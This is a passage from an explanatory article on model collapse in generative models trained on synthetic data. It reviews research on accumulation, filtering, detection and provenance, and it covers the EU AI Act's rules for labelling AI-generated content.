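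Repeated mixing with a constant share of real data did better in their theory, because the error again fell with more data. But in simulations with half the data real, five rounds of mixing gave worse results than training on the real half alone. In *A Theoretical Perspective*, Fu and colleagues (2025) also proved that a constant proportion of real data ensures convergence, for transformers (the networks behind most language models) that learn from examples in the prompt. Convergence means that the models stabilize, which can happen even if the synthetic data didn't help.

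The two linear results are compatible because they use different definitions of collapse. In the example with c = 0.1, ten generations of accumulation gave an error of 0.155, while the same amount of entirely real data would give about 0.01. The chain has avoided collapse as Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it, because its error is bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* compares the error with that from an equal amount of natural data, so the chain has collapsed under its definition.

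### Eight definitions in 28 papers

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three define it as error on real data rising at all, rising catastrophically or growing without limit. Four define it by the models' output, in which variety shrinks to nothing, rare cases vanish, distinct groups blur together or impossible examples appear. The last is based on how much a model gains from additional data.

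Their main example is the face experiment in which Alemohammad and colleagues kept all the real photographs. FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues saw this as a delayed decline, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse. The dispute is partly over what counts as collapse, since a doubled FID is a real loss of quality even if it never gets worse. The rest is about what happens in later generations, which the experiment didn't reach.

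Schaeffer and colleagues expect that error won't grow catastrophically in large models trained on accumulating web data. They expect models to lose rare cases, but don't know how many or how fast. They also calculate that sampling error alone would take trillions of generations to reduce web-scale data to a single outcome. This calculation, like a similar result from Suresh and colleagues, leaves out errors from training.

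Their review counts Martínez and colleagues and Alemohammad and colleagues among the early authors who assumed replacement, although both groups had also tested accumulation. That leaves out the flowers result, which is the hardest to reconcile with the optimistic view. The three main papers supporting that view share several authors, including Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, so they aren't independent confirmations.

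Later work supports the concern about rare cases. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on accumulated synthetic data strengthened mathematical skills the model already had and weakened those it was bad at. An average score can hide such a loss. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper, makes the related argument that synthetic text could easily swamp the little real data available for some languages and communities.

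### Filtering, editing and checking synthetic data

Besides keeping old data, another remedy is to choose the synthetic data more carefully. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, worked with the same family of image generators as Martínez's group. They passed each image through the first model, which had trained only on real images, and recorded its internal description of the image. The categories became harder to tell apart in these descriptions with each synthetic generation. They then trained a classifier on the descriptions of real images and discarded images that it couldn't classify with confidence. The filter outperformed existing remedies on several datasets without a growing training set. It requires a starting set known to be real, and it could discard unusual but genuine images.

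In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found that language models did worse as the synthetic share of their training data rose. They proposed editing human text instead of generating whole passages. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the proof behind this method assumes the number of edits shrinks by a fixed proportion each generation, but in Zhu and colleagues' own GPT-2 experiment the number fell only slightly.

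In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that error grows exponentially without enough real data, and proposed self-verification for when real data are scarce. Their proof and the one for the regression model rest on different assumptions, so the exponential growth is consistent with the regression model's linear growth under replacement.

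### Models that train on one another's output

Martínez and colleagues had wanted to combine the output of several generators in one training set. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) studied language models trained this way in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* Each model trained on some private real data, some real data shared with the other models, and synthetic data from all of them. The models learned concepts missing from their own real data, which they couldn't have learned from their own output. But their performance on shared tasks became more alike.

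Vu and colleagues also examined published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models, which suggest that developers reuse old data and add new web data. This is closer to accumulation than replacement. The descriptions become vague after 2023, so they are weaker evidence about current models.

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, extended the theory to networks of any shape. Near an equilibrium, the models are stable if each gives synthetic data a small enough weight. That weight must be smaller when errors grow as they pass from model to model. Exchanging synthetic data also makes the models more alike, even if their real data differ, so a stable group of models can still lose variety.

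### Deliberate use of synthetic data

Frontier models kept improving through 2026 while their developers deliberately used synthetic data. *It's All Training* (2026), by a team led by the company PleIAs, describes a public example, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens generated mainly from Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on it scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two models of the same design trained with about the same computing power on ordinary Wikipedia text and educational PDFs.

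This shows that synthetic data don't always make a model worse. But the team chose the source articles, controlled the types of question and used generators built on larger existing models. Unlike in the flower experiment, they didn't feed unfiltered output back into training generation after generation. Frontier model developers have little reason to try that, so their progress doesn't show what indiscriminate training would do.

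## Consequences for data provenance and labels on AI content

In their second paper, Martínez and colleagues wrote that developers would have to detect generated images to keep their datasets clean, because otherwise nobody could be sure that a sample was real. They weren't optimistic about detection. Detectors that look for generators' mistakes become less useful as the generators improve. Detection is also harder because new generators keep appearing and people edit or combine generated pictures before posting them. The group expected a continuing contest between generation and detection methods. They also doubted watermarks, hidden signals that a generator puts into its output, because other researchers had found ways to make them unreadable.

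Shumailov and colleagues saw no clear way to track generated text at scale, so they suggested that the organisations that build and deploy language models share the information needed to establish provenance (where a piece of content came from and how people or machines have altered it). Otherwise, they warned, it may become harder to train new models unless developers have web data from before text generators were common or direct access to human writing. Companies that crawled the web early would then have a lasting advantage.

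### Archives, filters and labels

A developer who wants real data can preserve dated archives, filter synthetic items out of new crawls, or look for labels that generators attached to their output. The experiments support these measures to very different degrees.

Archiving real data has the best support, because models degraded when synthetic data replaced real data, and usually degraded much less when some of the real data stayed in training. Removing every synthetic item seems less necessary, since error usually stayed bounded when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data and none of it was removed. But those experiments kept the original real data, so they also support archiving.

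Other results support filtering. In the first Martínez–Reviriego paper, the generated flower images degraded faster when the synthetic share was higher, even though all the photographs were kept. The error floor that Dohmatob and colleagues derived also rises with the square of that share. None of these experiments tested labels, which would help mainly by making synthetic items easier to find.

An archived copy of a webpage saved in 2021 can't contain text from ChatGPT, even if it reads like it, so checking it doesn't require a detector. The check must use the date the copy was saved, because someone may have rewritten a page that still carries a 2021 date.

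*Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Conde, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), a later paper whose authors include Martínez, Reviriego and Sarkar, gives an example of what an archive could protect. Most open language models lack a significant fraction of Spanish vocabulary and are therefore unlikely to use those words, which will become rarer in future training data and may eventually drop out of current use. An archive would preserve them, but it would contain no new words and nothing about later events. Shumailov and colleagues therefore also asked for a continuing supply of new data that language models didn't generate. Getting such data from the open web requires filters or labels.

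### How much of the web is synthetic

The best recent measurement of AI text on the web is the Pew Research Center study by Bestvater and colleagues. The Japanese blogger kaztaira (2026) describes the method in *「35％がAI製」ネット新規ページで米調査*. The researchers took about 490,000 English-language pages from the past five years of Common Crawl, a public web archive, and ran them through Open Pangram, a downloadable version of a commercial AI-text classifier. In the July 2026 sample, the classifier flagged 9.6% of all pages as written or substantially edited by AI, and 35% of those published since ChatGPT's release. The share was 9.4% on .com addresses, 1% on .edu and 0.8% on .gov.

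The flagged share is 9.6% for the whole crawl but 35% for recent pages, which suggests that most of the crawled pages are old. If nearly all the flagged pages are recent, recent pages make up only about 27% of the sample. In this respect, synthetic pages seem to be accumulating alongside older pages rather than replacing them, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues had argued. But a developer who collects only recent pages would get more than three times the synthetic share found in the whole crawl.

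The low figure for government sites also implies that the classifier wrongly flags less than about 1% of human-written government prose. If it wrongly flagged 5%, it would have flagged about 5% of those pages even if people had written all of them. The false-alarm rate may be higher on other kinds of writing, and the figures don't show how much AI text the classifier misses.

### What an imperfect filter achieves

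Suppose a developer crawls one million documents, 40% of them synthetic, and has a detector that catches 80% of the synthetic documents but wrongly removes 5% of the human ones. The filter removes 320,000 of the 400,000 synthetic documents and 30,000 of the 600,000 human ones. Of the 650,000 that remain, 80,000 (12.3%) are synthetic.

The error formula from Dohmatob and colleagues' regression model, σ²d/n + p²q², gives a rough estimate of this benefit. In this example, n is the number of documents, p is the synthetic share, σ² = q² = 1, and d = 10,000.

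| | Documents left | Synthetic share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000,000 | 40% | 0.170 |
| Detector in the example | 650,000 | 12.3% | 0.031 |
| Perfect detector | 600,000 | 0% | 0.017 |

The mediocre detector removes most of the avoidable error, even though it discards real data and leaves 80,000 synthetic documents in the dataset. Its weakness matters more in a larger dataset. With ten times as many documents, the error would be about 0.017 with this detector and 0.0017 with a perfect one, because adding data doesn't lower the error floor. Language models aren't linear regressions, so these numbers illustrate the trade-off but don't predict any real model's performance.

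The share of discarded documents that are human-written depends on how much of the crawl is synthetic. If 40% is synthetic, the share is about one in twelve. If only 10% is synthetic, as in the Pew sample, the same detector discards 80,000 synthetic documents and 45,000 human ones, so more than a third of what it removes is human-written. Filtering then lowers the synthetic share of the crawl from 10% to 2.3%, which may not justify losing that many human documents.

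It also matters which human documents the filter discards. Losing a random 5% would have little effect on a large crawl. But if the detector tends to misclassify text in one dialect or an unusual style, the filter could remove much of the little text that exists, and the next model would lose the same rare cases that model collapse threatens. Shumailov and colleagues point out that such low-probability events are often relevant to marginalised groups.

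### What European law requires

Labels could make filtering more accurate, and EU law now requires many of them. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers of generative AI systems must mark the systems' audio, image, video and text output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate rule, in force since August, requires organisations that use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

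Lawmakers wrote these rules to protect people from deception, not to keep training data clean. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list the intended beneficiaries, including the public, independent researchers, online platforms and copyright holders. The list is open-ended but doesn't mention developers collecting training data. They can still benefit, because software must be able to recognise and extract the marks without human help.

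Some of the exemptions matter more for training data than for readers. Providers don't have to mark image captions or alt-text, the short descriptions that webpages attach to pictures. But developers train image generators on pictures paired with such descriptions. Martínez and colleagues mention one training dataset, LAION-5B, with more than five billion captioned images. A real photograph with an AI-written caption could therefore enter a dataset unmarked. Source code is also exempt, although developers train language models on large amounts of it.

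AI translations are also exempt, and machine translations have long contaminated training data. Martínez and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Michel Simard about machine translations getting into the data used to train translation systems. For a language with little original writing online, unmarked translations could make up a large part of a new web crawl.

The rules also aren't retroactive. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), nobody has to label deepfakes generated before 2 August 2026. That date is more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and much of the output from those years is still online. And the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve the marks on content that passes through them. People can therefore use marks to identify synthetic content, but not to confirm that unmarked content is real.

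### Which marks a dataset builder can use

In June 2026, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that details how to mark AI content. According to the European Commission (2026), 103 organisations had signed the code's section for providers by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. For images, audio and video, the code generally calls for both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark.

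The metadata are the easier of the two for a dataset builder to use. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, writes that only C2PA currently fits the code's description. C2PA is an open standard for attaching a signed record of origin and edits to a file, so anyone can write a program to read these records in bulk. But the record sits alongside the picture, so a website or user can easily strip it out.

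A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive when the metadata are gone. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's effort to spread interoperable watermarking with SynthID, its own watermark. If several companies' generators use the same watermark, a dataset builder needs fewer detectors. This is a limited form of the cooperation that Shumailov and colleagues proposed.

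Access to the detectors is the main obstacle. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), providers must in principle offer detection free of charge, but the code guarantees free, unlimited access only to certain groups, including regulators, the media, fact-checkers and independent researchers. A university group like Martínez's would probably qualify, but a company checking a billion images for its next model would probably be subject to whatever limits each provider sets.

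Access to detectors may get easier in 2027. IPTC notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload images by hand to each AI company's system. Detectors that other programs can query would allow automated checks. Signatories also have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection interoperable, for example with a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. The Commission ultimately wants standard detectors that anyone can run on their own device. That would suit dataset builders best, because they wouldn't have to send billions of files to someone else's server.

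Text is harder to label because free-form text can't carry metadata, so the code relies on watermarks alone and requires them only for passages longer than 200 tokens. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude models. But the law firm PLMJ writes that the code restricts access to less reliable detection methods, such as watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. A language-model developer can look for its own watermark in a new crawl but may be unable to look for a competitor's.

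When content has lost its marks or never had any, a dataset builder has to rely on the kind of detection that Martínez and colleagues discussed in 2023. The code makes such detection optional for providers because, as the law firm Slaughter and May reports, the methods aren't yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements.

The group's doubts about watermarks matter less for training data than for catching deception. Someone who spreads a fake news photograph has good reason to remove the watermark, while most people who post a generated picture of a flower don't. A dataset builder can also accept some misses, since even the detector in the example, which missed a fifth of the synthetic documents, was much better than no detector.

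### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Even a label that nobody removes may contain too little information. Conde and colleagues started with 60 photographs of everyday scenes, ten each of people, elephants, toilets, trains, apples and fire hydrants. OpenAI's GPT-4o described each photograph, and the image generator DALL-E 3 made a new picture from the description. GPT-4o then described the new picture, and the cycle continued until each series contained 40 images, including the original.

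One series began with a child playing with a frisbee on a beach. By the fifth round the child was gone, and by the nineteenth the picture showed robed figures gathered beneath a mandala. Across all 60 series, the original subject was still present in 68% of the images after 10 rounds, 50% after 20 and 40% at the end. People, trains and apples appeared in around 80% of the images in their series, but fire hydrants in only 28%. GPT-4o also judged whether the subject was present, and was right about all 60 original photographs. Conde and colleagues tested only this pair of models, so other generators may drift more slowly or in other ways.

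In this experiment, repeated conversion between pictures and words removed information before any of the images could reach a training set. Nobody retrained a model, so it isn't a case of model collapse. But people do post such images online, and a yes-or-no AI label would be the same for the first generated beach scene and the last cosmic one.

The number of steps between a synthetic image and a real photograph matters to a developer who accepts some synthetic data, as the accumulation results suggest is often possible, but not to one who discards it all. An image one step from a photograph is likely to be a better guide to the real world than one 39 steps away. A provenance record that listed each step would let a developer keep the first image and drop the second.

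European law doesn't require such a record. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers need not keep a full chain of a file's origin and modifications, and the code makes more detailed provenance information optional. Signatories must still keep existing metadata, where technically feasible, when their systems transform marked content. That could preserve a picture's history through a series of direct edits. But in the experiment by Conde and colleagues, every new picture came from a written description, and free-form text can't carry metadata from one picture to the next.
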